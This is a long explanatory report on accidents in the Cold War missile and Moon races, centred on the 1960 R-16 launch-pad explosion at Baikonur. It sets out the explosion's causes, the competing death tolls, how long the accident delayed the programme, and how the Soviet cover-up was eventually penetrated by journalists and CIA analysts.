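# Accidents in the Cold War rocket races, hidden and public, and whether they slowed the competitors

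## What were the rocket races, and what would it mean for an accident to slow one?

The United States and the Soviet Union ran two rocket races during the Cold War. One, at its height from the late 1950s to the early 1960s, was to build a usable force of intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), rockets that could carry a nuclear warhead from one continent to another. The other was to land people on the Moon, which President John F. Kennedy made an American goal in May 1961 and the United States achieved in July 1969. The races shared engineers and factories, and at first even rockets. A version of the missile that the Soviet Union tested in August 1957 launched the first satellite, Sputnik, that October.

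Both countries had fatal accidents. A Soviet R-16 missile exploded on its launch pad in October 1960, a fire killed three American astronauts in the Apollo 1 spacecraft in January 1967, and the cosmonaut Vladimir Komarov died when Soyuz 1 crashed three months later. Whether these accidents slowed the competitors depends a good deal on what "slowed" means, who was racing whom, and what they were racing to achieve.

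### The missile race

The Soviet Union was the first to test an ICBM but was slow to deploy it. The former CIA analysts Bird and Bird, in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, date the first successful Soviet ICBM launch to August 1957 and the first American ICBM unit to 1959. They conclude that the United States was ahead in deployed missiles by 1961, and probably as early as 1959, when many Americans feared the Soviets were ahead.

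The problem was the R-7 missile, which came from Sergei Korolev's design bureau. (A design bureau was a Soviet organisation, led by a chief designer, that designed missiles or spacecraft and competed with other bureaus for work.) The R-7 burned kerosene with liquid oxygen, which has to stay extremely cold, so crews could not leave the missile fuelled for long. *Challenge to Apollo* (Siddiqi, 2000) reports that fuelling took eight to ten hours at best, and that crews had to drain the missile within ten hours if no launch order came. The Ministry of Defence had wanted about fifty launch pads, but because of the cost the country built only four, one of them for space launches.

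In May 1958 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, asked Korolev for a better ICBM and whether it could use storable propellants, which can stay in a missile's tanks for days. Korolev, who called them "the devil's venom", said that nobody could build an ICBM that way. Valentin Glushko, who designed the engines, told Khrushchev that it could be done and recommended another chief designer, Mikhail Yangel. That August the government approved Yangel's R-16. Its storable propellants would be hypergolic, meaning that the fuel and oxidiser ignite on contact with each other. They were also toxic and corroded ordinary tanks. In May 1959 Korolev won approval for a rival ICBM, the R-9, which again used liquid oxygen. A third chief designer, Vladimir Chelomey, was meanwhile working his way up from naval cruise missiles, with Khrushchev's son on his staff.

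On the American side, the Air Force was in charge and private companies built the missiles. According to the U.S. Space Force, a committee under the mathematician John von Neumann recommended in 1954 that the Air Force speed up Atlas, then the only American ICBM in development. The Air Force sent Brigadier General Bernard Schriever to Los Angeles to do this as head of a new Western Development Division. Atlas failed three tests in a row in the spring of 1959, but the National Park Service dates the deployment of the first three missiles to 31 October of that year, and by December 1962 there were 132 operational Atlas sites.

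In September 1961, American intelligence agencies estimated that the whole Soviet ICBM force had 10 to 25 launchers, according to the State Department's published *National Intelligence Estimate*. Air Force intelligence dissented and put the number at about 50. The agencies thought the force was small because Soviet leaders had probably decided around 1958 to deploy only a few of the cumbersome first missiles and press on with a second generation. If so, the Soviet position in this race depended on the second-generation R-16, whose first units became operational on 1 November 1961, according to RussianSpaceWeb.

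There was no day on which one side had "a usable force" and the missile race was over, so an accident's effect has to be judged by less clear-cut measures, such as when a missile entered service and how many launchers were ready in a given year.

### The Moon race

Kennedy (1961) set the finishing line for the race to the Moon in *Excerpt from the 'Special Message to the Congress on Urgent National Needs'*, where he asked the country to commit itself to landing a man there and bringing him back safely "before this decade is out". The space agency NASA directed the effort and hired companies to build the hardware, including North American Aviation for the Apollo command and service module and Grumman for the lunar lander. NASA compares the scale of the effort only to the Panama Canal and the wartime atomic bomb project.

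The Soviet Union divided its space work among rival chief designers instead of giving it to a single agency like NASA. Smithsonian magazine's *Why the Soviets Lost the Moon Race* likens the result to a socialist version of a competitive market in which people followed the rules half the time. The Soviet leadership did not approve a landing programme until 3 August 1964, more than three years after Kennedy's speech, and it approved two lunar programmes at once. Chelomey was to send a cosmonaut on a circumlunar flight, which goes around the Moon and back without landing or entering lunar orbit. Korolev was to land a cosmonaut on the Moon using his giant N-1 rocket. Yangel also designed a Moon rocket, but the government cancelled it before it was built.

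In 1965 Korolev tried to have the two programmes merged under his N-1, but he got only half of what he wanted. Siddiqi's history, published by NASA, describes an October compromise in which Korolev's bureau would build the circumlunar spacecraft and Chelomey's would supply the rocket, while the landing stayed a separate project with different hardware. When Korolev died in January 1966, his deputy Vasily Mishin took over. Mishin had less authority, and the military did not want the Moon flights. The defence minister, Rodion Malinovsky, had told fellow officers in 1965 that the country could not afford them and would not carry them out.

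The two sides also had different deadlines. Siddiqi explains that Soviet enterprises had to "present" the Communist Party with a gift at major celebrations, and the great celebration of the decade was the fiftieth anniversary of the October Revolution, in the first week of November 1967. The end of the decade had no particular significance in Moscow. The leading designers did not believe they could land anyone on the Moon by 1967, so they settled on a circumlunar flight as the gift. An accident that delayed the flight by two months could make it miss the anniversary. Kennedy's deadline allowed a landing at any time before the decade ended, and Apollo 11 met it with five months to spare.

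These are the main dates in both races, most of them from Erickson, in *Revisiting the U.S.-Soviet space race* (2018), Siddiqi and Smithsonian magazine.

| Date | Side | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 4 October 1957 | Soviet Union | Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, reaches orbit |
| 3 November 1957 | Soviet Union | A second Sputnik carries the dog Laika into orbit |
| 31 January 1958 | United States | Explorer 1, the first American satellite, reaches orbit |
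| 13 September 1959 | Soviet Union | Luna 2 becomes the first probe to reach the Moon |
| 31 October 1959 | United States | The Air Force deploys its first three Atlas D ICBMs |
| 15 December 1959 | Soviet Union | The first R-7 missile pad goes on alert |
| 24 October 1960 | Soviet Union | An R-16 missile explodes on its launch pad at Baikonur |
| 12 April 1961 | Soviet Union | Yuri Gagarin becomes the first human in orbit |
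| 25 May 1961 | United States | Kennedy sets the goal of a Moon landing |
| 1 November 1961 | Soviet Union | The first R-16 units become operational |
| 28 May 1964 | United States | A Saturn I rocket puts a dummy Apollo spacecraft into orbit |
| 3 August 1964 | Soviet Union | The leadership approves circumlunar and landing programmes |
| February 1966 | Soviet Union | Luna 9 makes the first soft landing on the Moon, without a crew |
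| 27 January 1967 | United States | Fire in the Apollo 1 spacecraft during a ground test |
| 24 April 1967 | Soviet Union | Soyuz 1 crashes on its return to Earth |
| September 1968 | Soviet Union | Zond 5 flies around the Moon without a crew |
| November 1968 | Soviet Union | Zond 6 flies around the Moon without a crew |
| December 1968 | United States | Apollo 8 carries three astronauts into lunar orbit |
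| February 1969 | Soviet Union | The first N-1 launch fails |
| 3 July 1969 | Soviet Union | The second N-1 explodes at its launch pad |
| 20 July 1969 | United States | Apollo 11 lands on the Moon |

### What "slowed" can mean

People who say an accident slowed a race may mean any of four things, and evidence for one is often not evidence for another.

The easiest delay to measure is the flight gap, the time from an accident to the next flight of the same kind, such as the next crewed flight. Flights also pause for other reasons, so a long gap doesn't prove that an accident slowed a program. Erickson notes that no cosmonaut flew for two years before Soyuz 1, while the Americans flew ten Gemini missions, and no fatal accident in space had caused that pause.

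An accident can also make a programme reach its final goal later than it otherwise would have. Most people care about this kind of delay, but it is much harder to establish because nobody can observe when the programme would have reached its goal without the accident. The official schedule is a poor guide to that date. In June 1964 the Soviet government moved the first N-1 test flight from 1965 to 1966, but the rocket first flew in February 1969, about three years after the revised date. Lack of money explains a good part of that delay. Korolev complained in May 1964 that the Ministry of Defence had cut that year's funds for building the N-1 launch site from 11 million roubles to 4 million. With schedules this unreliable, attributing the whole gap between the planned and actual dates to an accident would greatly overstate the delay it caused.

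An accident on one side might also lead its rival to ease off, out of caution or because the pressure is gone. But outsiders are poor judges of this. On 23 July 1963 the British astronomer Bernard Lovell, just back from the Soviet Union, wrote to NASA's deputy administrator that the Soviets had rejected a crewed Moon landing, at least for the time being. His source was the president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences. Four days later Korolev sent the heads of the defence industry a formal proposal that made a crewed landing the primary goal of lunar exploration.

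Finally, the race itself may end or turn into cooperation. Kennedy proposed a joint expedition to the Moon at the United Nations on 20 September 1963, and on 1 November Khrushchev said publicly that he was giving the idea due attention. No accident prompted the offer or the reply. As far as Siddiqi can tell, Khrushchev had softened partly because Korolev had told him in June that a landing would cost ten to twelve billion roubles. Kennedy was killed three weeks after Khrushchev's statement, and his successor had much less interest in the idea.

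### Slack, and the critical path

A year's delay after an accident can set back the goal by less than a year, because a large project is many jobs running side by side and only some of them set the finishing date. The chain of jobs that sets it is called the critical path. A job off that path has slack, meaning time it can lose before anyone else has to wait for it.

Suppose that a Moon programme needs an engine and a lander before it can begin six months of final assembly and testing. The engine will be ready in month 24 and the lander in month 33. Assembly starts in month 33, the programme finishes in month 39, and the engine has 9 months of slack. Now an engine explodes on the test stand and the repair takes 12 months. The engine is ready in month 36, assembly starts then, and the programme finishes in month 42. A delay of 12 months has moved the finish by 3. In general:

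*shift in the finish = delay − slack, or zero if the slack is larger.*

If the repair had taken 8 months, it would not have delayed the finish. The same accident to the lander, which had no slack, would have delayed the finish by the full 12 months.

Now suppose the lander was already in trouble and would not have been ready until month 37 whatever happened to the engine. Then the engine accident did not delay the programme, even though everybody who worked on it remembers the terrible year they spent rebuilding the engine. To judge whether an accident slowed a programme, one has to know what else was late, as well as how long the repair took.

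In September 1961, NASA adopted a Navy scheduling method, the Program Evaluation and Review Technique, and used it to sort some 90,000 key events in Apollo by sequence and duration, according to Erickson. Historians of the Soviet programme have to rely more on diaries, letters and decrees, so their estimates of slack in the Soviet schedule are rougher.

### Forced delay and restraint

The last distinction is between forced delay and restraint. A forced delay is the time a programme needs to replace lost hardware or repair a fault. When the N-1 exploded in July 1969, for example, it destroyed one of the two launch pads, and Nikolai Kamanin, the general in charge of the cosmonauts, wrote in his diary that the failure had caused a delay of another year or year and a half. Restraint is a deliberate choice to go slower or take less risk when going faster is possible.

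It is not always clear whether a delay was forced or chosen. In late 1968 the Soviet Union had a real chance of sending two cosmonauts around the Moon in early December, just ahead of Apollo 8. Zond 5 and Zond 6 had both made the trip without a crew, but both had suffered key failures on the return to Earth, and the authorities cancelled the crewed flight. In a sense they were forced to, because the spacecraft was not fit to carry people. But they could have taken the risk, and they knew what they were giving up. I would count it as mostly restraint, though of a narrow kind, since they declined one flight and kept racing. The N-1's builders made the opposite choice when they skipped ground tests of the complete first stage to save time and money, over the objections of Korolev's own deputy Leonid Voskresensky, who resigned.

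An explosion in Kazakhstan does not damage a launch pad in Florida, so if the Americans had slowed down after a Soviet accident, it would have been by choice or for an unrelated reason. They might, for instance, have checked their own rocket for the same fault and stopped to fix it, which is a much smaller concession than giving up the lead. Either choice would have required them to know about the accident.

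## What happened on the R-16 launch pad in October 1960, and how much time did it cost?

The R-7, the Soviet Union's only ICBM in 1960, would have been of little use in a war because an enemy could have destroyed it on its pad long before it was ready to launch. Fuelling was slow, and the whole preparation of an improved version, the R-7A, took more than 20 hours, according to the Kyiv Polytechnic Institute.

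Yangel designed the R-16 to solve this. It burned a hydrazine compound with nitric acid, both of which stay liquid at ordinary temperatures. The acid ate away at the seals in pumps and valves, so crews could keep an R-16 fuelled for only a few days at a time, according to The Space Review's *Unleashing hell*. That was still long enough to fuel the missiles in a crisis and wait. The R-16 was also compact enough for an underground silo, and it steered itself, whereas the R-7 depended on a network of ground stations.

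### Why the missile had to fly by 7 November

Marshal Mitrofan Nedelin commanded the Strategic Missile Forces and chaired the R-16's State Commission, the body of officials, officers and designers that approved each test flight. He and Yangel wanted to present Khrushchev with a successful launch for 7 November, the anniversary of the Bolshevik Revolution. Khrushchev had added to the pressure days before the planned launch by telling the United Nations, as Siddiqi recounts, that his country was turning out strategic rockets "like sausages from a machine", a claim that was untrue for ICBMs.

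The 7 November holiday may have brought the R-16's first launch forward by eight months. Smithsonian magazine's *The Nedelin Disaster* (2010) cites the memoirs of Boris Chertok, a deputy of Korolev's. Chertok wrote that the first launch was due in July 1961 and the rocket was ahead of schedule when Nedelin decided to fly it by 7 November 1960.

Yangel sent the first R-16 to the Baikonur test range in September even though his engineers still had many technical problems to solve. Veterans of the range later agreed that the missile had problems from the first day of testing, 26 September. On 3 October the State Commission set the launch for 23 October.

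### Two days on the launch pad

The launch crew took the missile to its pad on the morning of 21 October and filled the tanks on the 23rd. Everyone without a job to do was supposed to leave before the fuelling, but Nedelin, Yangel and about 150 other people stayed. RussianSpaceWeb's *Nedelin's disaster*, a detailed reconstruction from memoirs and released documents, explains that the head of the range, General Konstantin Gerchik, felt unable to enforce the rule while his commander was breaking it.

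The missile then leaked more than 140 drops a minute, which the managers accepted as long as a chemical unit kept the leak contained. A more serious fault involved the membranes in the pipes, which kept the propellants away from the engines until small explosive charges broke them shortly before launch. The technicians sent a command to break the membranes on the second stage's oxidiser line, but because of flaws in the control panel's circuits, the charges broke the membranes on the first stage's fuel line instead. Once those were broken, the missile could stay fuelled for no more than two days.

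A few minutes later the charges on the valves of a first-stage engine fired on their own, and a distributor that supplied the missile with electricity failed. The crew stopped work at about six in the evening to replace the valves and the distributor, and the managers postponed the launch until the next day.

Workers made all these repairs on a fully fuelled missile. Gerchik later claimed that his team had proposed draining it and taking it off the pad, and that the managers refused. NOVA's *Mishaps of the Space Age* also reports that Nedelin rejected the workers' suggestion to drain it. According to some accounts, he shouted that nobody would get such a chance in a nuclear war.

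The crew had no procedure for draining the missile, and the propellants were so corrosive that it would have been unusable for another launch attempt. More R-16s were in production at the factory in Dnepropetrovsk, but none was at the range, so draining this one would very probably have meant missing the 7 November date.

On 24 October the crew started again. The State Commission gathered at an observation point 800 metres from the pad, where workers had built it a wooden terrace. The Kremlin had called Nedelin at least twice that day to ask when the missile would fly. When the launch team announced another half-hour delay, he was driven to the pad to find out what was going on. Gerchik ordered a chair for him, and he sat down 15 to 20 metres from the rocket. His subordinates followed him.

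By then the technicians were so short of time that they ran several tests and launch preparations at once. One engineer had the only available diagram of the missile's electrical system, but the guards would not let him onto the pad.

A device called the programming current distributor, which switched on the missile's systems in a fixed order, set off the explosion. Earlier tests had left it in its post-launch position, and somebody had to return it to zero. As it moved back, it would send a command to open the valve that controlled ignition of the second-stage engine. The designers had included this command as a backup in case the main system failed to start the engine in flight.

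Resetting the distributor would have been harmless if the missile's own power had been off. But the crew had already switched on the batteries in both stages, apparently because they worried about how the batteries would work in the cold. They had also broken the second stage's membranes, so only one valve kept the propellants out of the engine. Khrushchev's son Sergei later quoted a witness in the command bunker who heard one person ask whether to move the distributor to zero and another tell him to go ahead.

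The second-stage engine lit at 6:45 p.m., about half an hour before the planned launch. Its flame burned into the tank of the first stage below, and the missile exploded. About 250 people were near it. Many died within seconds. Others ran, but they had to get over the fence around the pad, and the fresh tar was melting under their feet. Some jumped into wells dug around the launch complex and suffocated in the fumes. When the first survivors reached the hospital, officials refused to tell the doctors which chemical had poisoned the patients, because it was secret. They told the doctors only after several demands.

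Yangel survived because he had left for a cigarette with a general and two engineers. The engineers reportedly hoped to talk him into another delay during the break.

The official investigators' findings fit the bunker witness's account. They concluded that the direct cause was a control system that allowed the valve to open during preparations, and that resetting the distributor before turning on the missile's power would have prevented the fire. They had good evidence because a general in the bunker had shouted at his men to leave the switches on the main panel as they were. The first Soviet article on the disaster, published in 1989, instead suggested that a technician had plugged a first-stage cable into a second-stage socket.

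Two steps done in the wrong order are enough to explain the loss of the missile, but not the number of deaths. The same mistake would have destroyed the rocket and the launch pad but killed far fewer people if the commission had been on its terrace and everyone without a job at the pad had been sent away.

### How many people died

The most reliable casualty figures are 74 dead (57 military and 17 civilian) and 49 injured. They come from a list of names that the acting head of the range signed on 27 and 28 October. The Communist Party kept the list in a secret archive until Boris Yeltsin's government released it.

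Two of the competing totals start from these same 74 people. A state commission reported in 1994 that four more had died in hospital, which makes 78. The Russian Ministry of Emergency Situations' *День, когда не стартуют ракеты на Байконуре* ("The day when rockets do not launch at Baikonur", 2024) still gives 78 as the official figure. RussianSpaceWeb reports that 16 of the injured died and adds two soldiers whose bodies were found outside the perimeter after the list was complete, which makes 92. The totals differ by 14, mostly because the sources disagree about how many of the injured died.

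Chertok puts the death toll at 126. Siddiqi uses the same figure but notes that other accounts range from 92 to 165. In 2010 the Russian space agency also cited Chertok's figure, but warned that the true number could be anywhere from 60 to 150. The low end of that range is hard to accept because 74 of the dead are named on record. If Chertok is right, the later counts missed between 34 and 48 people. This is possible, because the fire left little of some victims, but it is a lot of people for an army to leave uncounted.

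The graves don't establish the death toll. In *Disaster at the Cosmodrome*, the space writer Oberg (1990) counted 54 name plaques around the mass grave, and his guide guessed that the authorities had sent about 40 other bodies home. Together these make about 94, close to the count of 92, but that total depends on the guide's guess. RussianSpaceWeb reports 84 soldiers and officers in the same grave, which is more than its own total of 74 military dead. A death toll between 78 and 92 looks most likely.

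### How long the R-16 stood still

Khrushchev sent Leonid Brezhnev to Baikonur the next morning with a group of investigators. Brezhnev told the staff that he did not intend to punish anybody, since the guilty had already been punished. The investigators blamed overconfidence among the test managers and recommended more tests of the control system, a review of the order of launch preparations, and better safety measures. They also wanted the damaged pad repaired within 10 to 15 days and test flights to resume in November. That schedule would have limited the delay from the worst rocket accident in history to about a month.

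It took a little longer than that. Most of these dates come from RussianSpaceWeb's *The R-16 intercontinental ballistic missile*; the day counts are calculated from them.

| Event | Date | Days after the explosion |
|---|---|---|
| Investigators' target for resuming tests | November 1960 | 8 to 37 |
| Second missile arrives at the range | 1 January 1961 | 69 |
| First launch, which fails | 2 February 1961 | 101 |
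| First roughly normal flight | 16 May 1961 | 204 |
| The military formally accepts the missile | 20 October 1961 | 361 |
| First units become operational | 1 November 1961 | 373 |

On the flight of 2 February, the second stage lost control of its heading after 165 seconds, and the missile came down north of Tomsk in Siberia. Some accounts wrongly describe the flight as a success.

Many of the people in charge had to be replaced after the accident. Marshal Kirill Moskalenko took over the Strategic Missile Forces, and General Andrei Sokolov took over the State Commission. Boris Konoplev, the chief designer of the control system, had died on the pad, so Vladimir Sergeev replaced him and led the work on improving the system. Yangel was in hospital, and one of his engineers, Vitaliy Chekhovskiy, prepared the next missiles in his place. Sokolov made named individuals responsible for every technical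 problem during preparation and had the crews document everything they did in the assembly building.

The dates suggest that the new rules hardly slowed the work. The first missile had been in testing at the range for 28 days when it exploded, half an hour before its planned launch. The second went from the start of testing to launch in 29 days. Nearly all the lost time had passed before the second missile reached Baikonur, while Sergeev's bureau reworked the control system and the factory prepared the missile. A fatal silo fire at Baikonur in 1963, on the anniversary of the explosion, suggests that other crews may not have learned the same lessons.

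The explosion probably delayed the first launch by two to three months, and by 101 days at most. Even if Nedelin had given way on the evening of 23 October and let the crew drain the missile, the launch would have slipped by some weeks, because the programme would still have needed another missile and a repaired control panel.

If the first launch was originally due in July 1961, as Chertok recalled, the R-16 flew five months early even after the accident killed scores of the people who worked on it. But the evidence for July is thin. It rests on the memory of a man who worked for a rival design bureau, and RussianSpaceWeb mentions no target set before the October one. Some of the known facts do fit a July date. Engineers first test-fired the propulsion units of both stages only in August 1960, and the missile was clearly not ready in October, as one would expect if Nedelin had moved the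 launch forward. But Gerchik dated the creation of the State Commission to February 1960, which would be very early for a launch in the summer of 1961, although another general dated it to September.

Even if Chertok was right, it doesn't follow that the accident cost nothing, because by October 1960 nobody was planning to wait until July.

### The flight tests, and the missiles in Cuba

Getting the R-16 to fly properly took most of 1961. Only two of the first 12 launches, up to the middle of August, went more or less normally, and one missile fell 500 metres from a launch pad. But eight of the last ten flights succeeded.

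Oberg thinks the early failures were probably due to the loss of so many experienced engineers. He may be partly right. Konoplev's bureau lost three people and Yangel's lost six, including two of his deputies, and the officer directly responsible for R-16 testing at the range also died. About half of the first 12 flights went wrong because of control or stabilisation problems, which was Konoplev's field. But the control system had been the weakest part of the missile while Konoplev was alive, and it caused the accident that killed him. New missiles also often fail without a earlier disaster to explain it, as Atlas did three times in a row in 1959. The loss of these engineers may have added weeks or months to the tests, and there is no way to tell which.

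Oberg also speculates, as he himself acknowledges, that the accident helped to bring on the Cuban missile crisis. By early 1962 the Americans were deploying ICBMs by the squadron, and Khrushchev, who was far behind, decided to put shorter-range missiles in Cuba. Following the space historian Curtis Peebles, Oberg suggests that Khrushchev would not have needed to do this if the R-16 had succeeded sooner.

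A rough calculation makes this hard to believe. By 1965 the Soviet Union had 186 launchers for the R-16. (The Space Review gives 202, but may have counted missiles instead.) If the launchers were added at an even rate from late 1961, that is four or five a month. A delay of three or four months would then have left Khrushchev 12 to 20 launchers short, and probably fewer, because construction tends to start slowly. The Americans had 132 Atlas sites alone by the end of 1962, so he would have been far behind even without the explosion. The argument works only if the accident caused a year or more of the R-16's delay, and the dates don't allow for one that long.

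This report calls an accident absorbed if the programme repairs the fault and resumes with its goal, funding and deadline unchanged. The R-16 disaster nearly meets this definition. It killed several of the leaders, and the programme missed its 7 November deadline, but within days the government was planning to fly again, and it later deployed the missile in large numbers.

### Did the explosion hold up Gagarin?

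The R-16 had nothing to do with putting people in space, but Glushko's engine bureau and the institute that made the gyroscopes supplied both the R-16 and Vostok, the spacecraft that would carry Yuri Gagarin. Nedelin had also chaired Vostok's State Commission. The dead included Alexander Nosov, who had pressed the launch button for Sputnik, and Yevgeny Ostashev, who led the testing of Korolev's rockets at the range. Ostashev had come to the R-16 pad only to get Nedelin's signature on some papers.

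On 11 October 1960, less than two weeks before the explosion, the Soviet leadership secretly approved a crewed Vostok flight for December. Siddiqi has no doubt that the disaster delayed the flight. Active work on Vostok did not resume for more than two weeks, and by 10 November the programme's leaders had accepted that December was unrealistic and that late February 1961 was the best they could hope for.

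The explosion is hard to blame for the whole delay, because Vostok had problems of its own. A test spacecraft launched on 1 December with two dogs aboard fired its braking engine too briefly, which would have brought it down outside Soviet territory. The designers had installed an explosive charge to keep the spacecraft out of foreign hands, and it destroyed the spacecraft and killed the dogs.

Three weeks later, on 22 December, the rocket's new third stage failed on the way up, and the capsule landed in deep snow in a remote part of Siberia. The ejection seat had slammed into the side of the hatch and stayed inside. The two parts of the spacecraft had separated only because the heat of re-entry burned through their connections. The dogs were still alive when rescuers got them out on Christmas Day, but a cosmonaut in that seat might have fared worse.

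These faults were in the spacecraft and its rocket, not the R-16, and would have shown up whenever the tests took place. The December plan had also called for nearly double the launch rate that Korolev's bureau had managed in the summer, when one of its three attempts had ended in an explosion 28 seconds after lift-off. Without the accident on Yangel's pad, the test flights might have begun in mid-November, and the engineers would have found the same problems two or three weeks sooner, which is about the longest delay the accident could have caused. Gagarin might then have flown in late March.

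Two or three weeks was a significant delay in this race. Gagarin flew on 12 April 1961, only 23 days before Alan Shepard became the first American in space on 5 May. The Soviet Union had just enough time to spare to lose those weeks and still come first. A two-month pause after the explosion might well have changed who was first in space, although Shepard's flight did not reach orbit.

### Titan accidents in the United States

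A country with a free press and an elected Congress might be more likely than a secretive dictatorship to stop and reconsider after an accident like this. The American missile force also had serious accidents, so its record is a partial test of that idea.

On 3 December 1960, less than six weeks after the R-16 explosion, a crew at Vandenberg Air Force Base in California was lowering a fuelled Titan I back into its silo after a test. The elevator failed, the missile fell to the bottom, and the explosion wrecked the silo but killed nobody. Titan I used liquid oxygen and had to be raised to the surface before launch, so the silo needed an elevator that could carry a fuelled missile. The Air Force continued the programme and declared the first Titan I squadron operational in April 1962.

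The worse accident came on 9 August 1965, near Searcy in Arkansas. Contractors were modifying a silo that held a Titan II, a later missile that, like the R-16, used storable hypergolic propellants. A fire filled the silo with smoke and killed 53 workers. Only two of those inside escaped. The Air Force had removed the warhead before the work began but left the propellants in the missile. If the missile had exploded, the accident would have been much more like the one at Baikonur.

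These accidents are only partly comparable to the R-16 explosion. At Vandenberg the Air Force lost equipment but no people, so the public had little reason for outrage. By 1965 Titan II was already on duty in dozens of silos, so a fire in one could not delay the missile's development. We can't tell from either accident how Americans would have reacted if an explosion had killed the head of their missile force and 80 or 90 others just before a first launch. But the deaths in Arkansas were public from the start, and they did not turn the country against the missile. The Air Force put the silo back on alert in 1966 and kept Titan II in service until 1987.

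## How was the 1960 disaster hidden, and what did the United States know?

The Soviet government at first announced only one death, and it lied about the cause. On 25 October 1960, the day after the explosion, the official news agency TASS reported that Marshal Nedelin had died in an air crash. The next day, newspapers printed a short notice that gave no details and named no one else. Nedelin's funeral took place in Red Square on 27 October.

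Nedelin was too prominent for the government to hide his death. Most of the other dead were soldiers and engineers little known outside the missile programme. Officials advised their relatives to say that they too had died in a plane crash, according to RussianSpaceWeb. The Space Review notes that the government also announced the deaths of two other senior officials in the following weeks, again without details. Because the notices came out separately, newspaper readers had little reason to connect them.

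People in the closed town next to the test range had seen the flashes and knew many of the victims. Even there, the authorities took three years to put up a memorial at the mass grave. Oberg reports that in 1990 an official at the range's museum told a visitor that anyone who knew about all the explosions and deaths would be horrified by "the size of the deceptions".

### How the story got out

The air-crash story went unchallenged in print for about six weeks. On 8 December 1960 an Italian news agency, Continentale, reported that Nedelin had died in a "catastrophic explosion" at a missile site along with 100 other leading soldiers and scientists. The New York Times picked up the story two days later. The agency was right about how Nedelin died and close on the number of dead, which was probably between 78 and 92. But journalists in Moscow were also hearing that a giant rocket had killed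 hundreds "in Siberia", and outsiders had no good way to tell which reports were true. Oberg recalls that such stories soon became mixed with legends of dead cosmonauts and super-weapons.

The next important account came from Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel who spied for Britain and the United States. The CIA's *Various Aspects of Soviet Ballistic Missile Development Up to July 1961* (1963) doesn't name its source, but the story matches his. In this version, Nedelin and many specialists gathered to test a nuclear-powered engine in time for the November anniversary. The missile failed to lift off, and after about fifteen minutes they came out of their concrete shelter. The second stage then ignited early and broke through the first, killing up to 300 people. The source blamed pressure and haste.

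He was right about the second stage and the hurry. But he was wrong about the engine, which was an ordinary chemical one, and about the launch order, which nobody had yet given. His death toll was more than three times too high. He also claimed that people had died in attempts to reach orbit before Gagarin, though he could give no names or dates. An intelligence officer reading his account in 1963 would have had good reason to treat it with caution.

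The public first read Penkovsky's version in October 1965, after the Soviet Union had executed him. Victor Zorza of Britain's Guardian had apparently seen his papers shortly before publication, and American newspapers repeated the story, including the Washington Post in *Soviet Secret Weapon Killed 300 in '60 Blast* (1965). Khrushchev mentioned the disaster in the memoirs he had smuggled out of the country, published in the United States in 1970, but did not hint at any part he might have played in it. The Soviet émigré Zhores Medvedev, who was often right about such things, said that the rocket had been meant for the Moon.

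In his 1981 book *Red Star in Orbit*, Oberg wrote that he thought the rocket had been going to Mars, which was a sensible guess at the time. The Soviet Union had tried and failed to launch two Mars probes, on 10 and 14 October 1960, and it usually prepared three vehicles for a major space effort. The planets would soon move out of position for another attempt, which would explain why Nedelin was in such a hurry. Oberg also believed that the R-7 was the only large Soviet rocket flying in 1960.

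Several facts didn't fit Oberg's theory that the rocket was meant to launch a Mars probe. The ships that tracked the Mars probes had set off for home before the explosion. Yangel, whose name kept coming up in connection with the accident, had not worked on the Mars launches. The R-7's pad was in use again five weeks later, so a fully fuelled rocket could hardly have blown up on it. Penkovsky had mentioned funerals at a rocket plant in Ukraine that turned out to do only military work. By 1988 Oberg was losing faith in his theory, and as his next book went to press he regretted not having suggested that the rocket was an ICBM.

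In April 1989, the magazine Ogonyok published the first account of the disaster in the official Soviet media and identified the rocket as the R-16. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Reveal Details of ’60 Launch-Pad Disaster*, the article said that workers had broken safety rules in their haste, but gave the number of dead only as "significant".

A year later, on 12 April 1990, Soviet television showed film of a rocket exploding and people on fire running from it, but didn't say which accident it was. A Russian source released film of the disaster later in the 1990s. By then, viewers knew what it showed.

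### How the CIA worked it out

The newspaper stories of October 1965 almost certainly prompted the CIA to write a top-secret report that month on what it knew. The Space Review's *A mystery, wrapped in an enigma, surrounding an explosion* quotes the report's main findings. The analysts accepted the substance of the stories about Nedelin's death but had no evidence that the Soviet Union had experimented with nuclear propulsion.

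The CIA had several independent clues to the disaster. The first was evidence, probably from intercepted communications, of a long and unsuccessful attempt to launch an ICBM on 23 and 24 October 1960. Another source recorded a possible explosion near the Aral Sea on the 24th, shortly after the launch time. The CIA has not revealed this source, but it was probably a network of instruments that detected vibrations in the ground or very low sounds in the air. The CIA also had no evidence of an air crash anywhere in the Soviet Union that day.

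Many aircraft then flew to the range. In the week of 25 October, air traffic between the range and Dnepropetrovsk, which had a major missile factory, was the heaviest the CIA had ever seen. Aerial photographs of the two finished launch complexes showed that anyone returning to base from the control bunkers had to walk past the pad, so an explosion while people were passing would have killed many of them. An informant had also said that an aircraft factory had received an order for 60 or 70 aluminium coffins. This was close to the 74 names on the secret official list, but that may be a coincidence.

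The analysts then asked which rocket had failed. The R-7 was very reliable by then, and both the launch difficulties and the flights to Dnepropetrovsk suggested a different rocket. The Soviets launched no ICBM for twelve weeks after the failed attempt, and the next one they launched was an R-7. A fault in a new launch pad would have taken less time to fix. The Soviets first tried to launch a new type of missile on 2 February 1961, and a second new type flew in April.

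In the main text, the analysts would not say whether the February or the April missile had exploded. If it was the February missile, they wrote, the repair had taken four months, and if it was the April one, six. If it was neither, the Soviets had still not solved the problem five years later. But in a footnote they wrote that they believed the missile was the first SS-7, the American name for the R-16, and they were correct.

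The flights were probably the best clue to the missile's identity, because they pointed to the place where Yangel's bureau built it. The twelve-week gap was much weaker evidence, and its length would have been a very misleading measure of the accident. The last ICBM launch had been in July, so the Soviets had already gone three months without one when the R-16 exploded. In an estimate of 25 April 1961, the CIA (1961) described the whole period as a lull of nearly six months, similar to one in 1958, and noted that space launches, which used the same rockets and facilities, often took place during these lulls.

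The analysts could work out that something had exploded and roughly where, but they could not establish the cause or exactly how many people had died. No instrument outside the Soviet Union could show that somebody had reset a switch after connecting the batteries.

### What the Americans believed at the time

A reconnaissance satellite photographed the range a few weeks after the explosion, and an intelligence officer told Oberg two decades later that the scorched area was "tremendous". But the government said nothing publicly about the pictures. It is unclear when the CIA first connected the explosion with the R-16. A good 1965 reconstruction of the disaster came too late to affect the missile race of 1960 and 1961.

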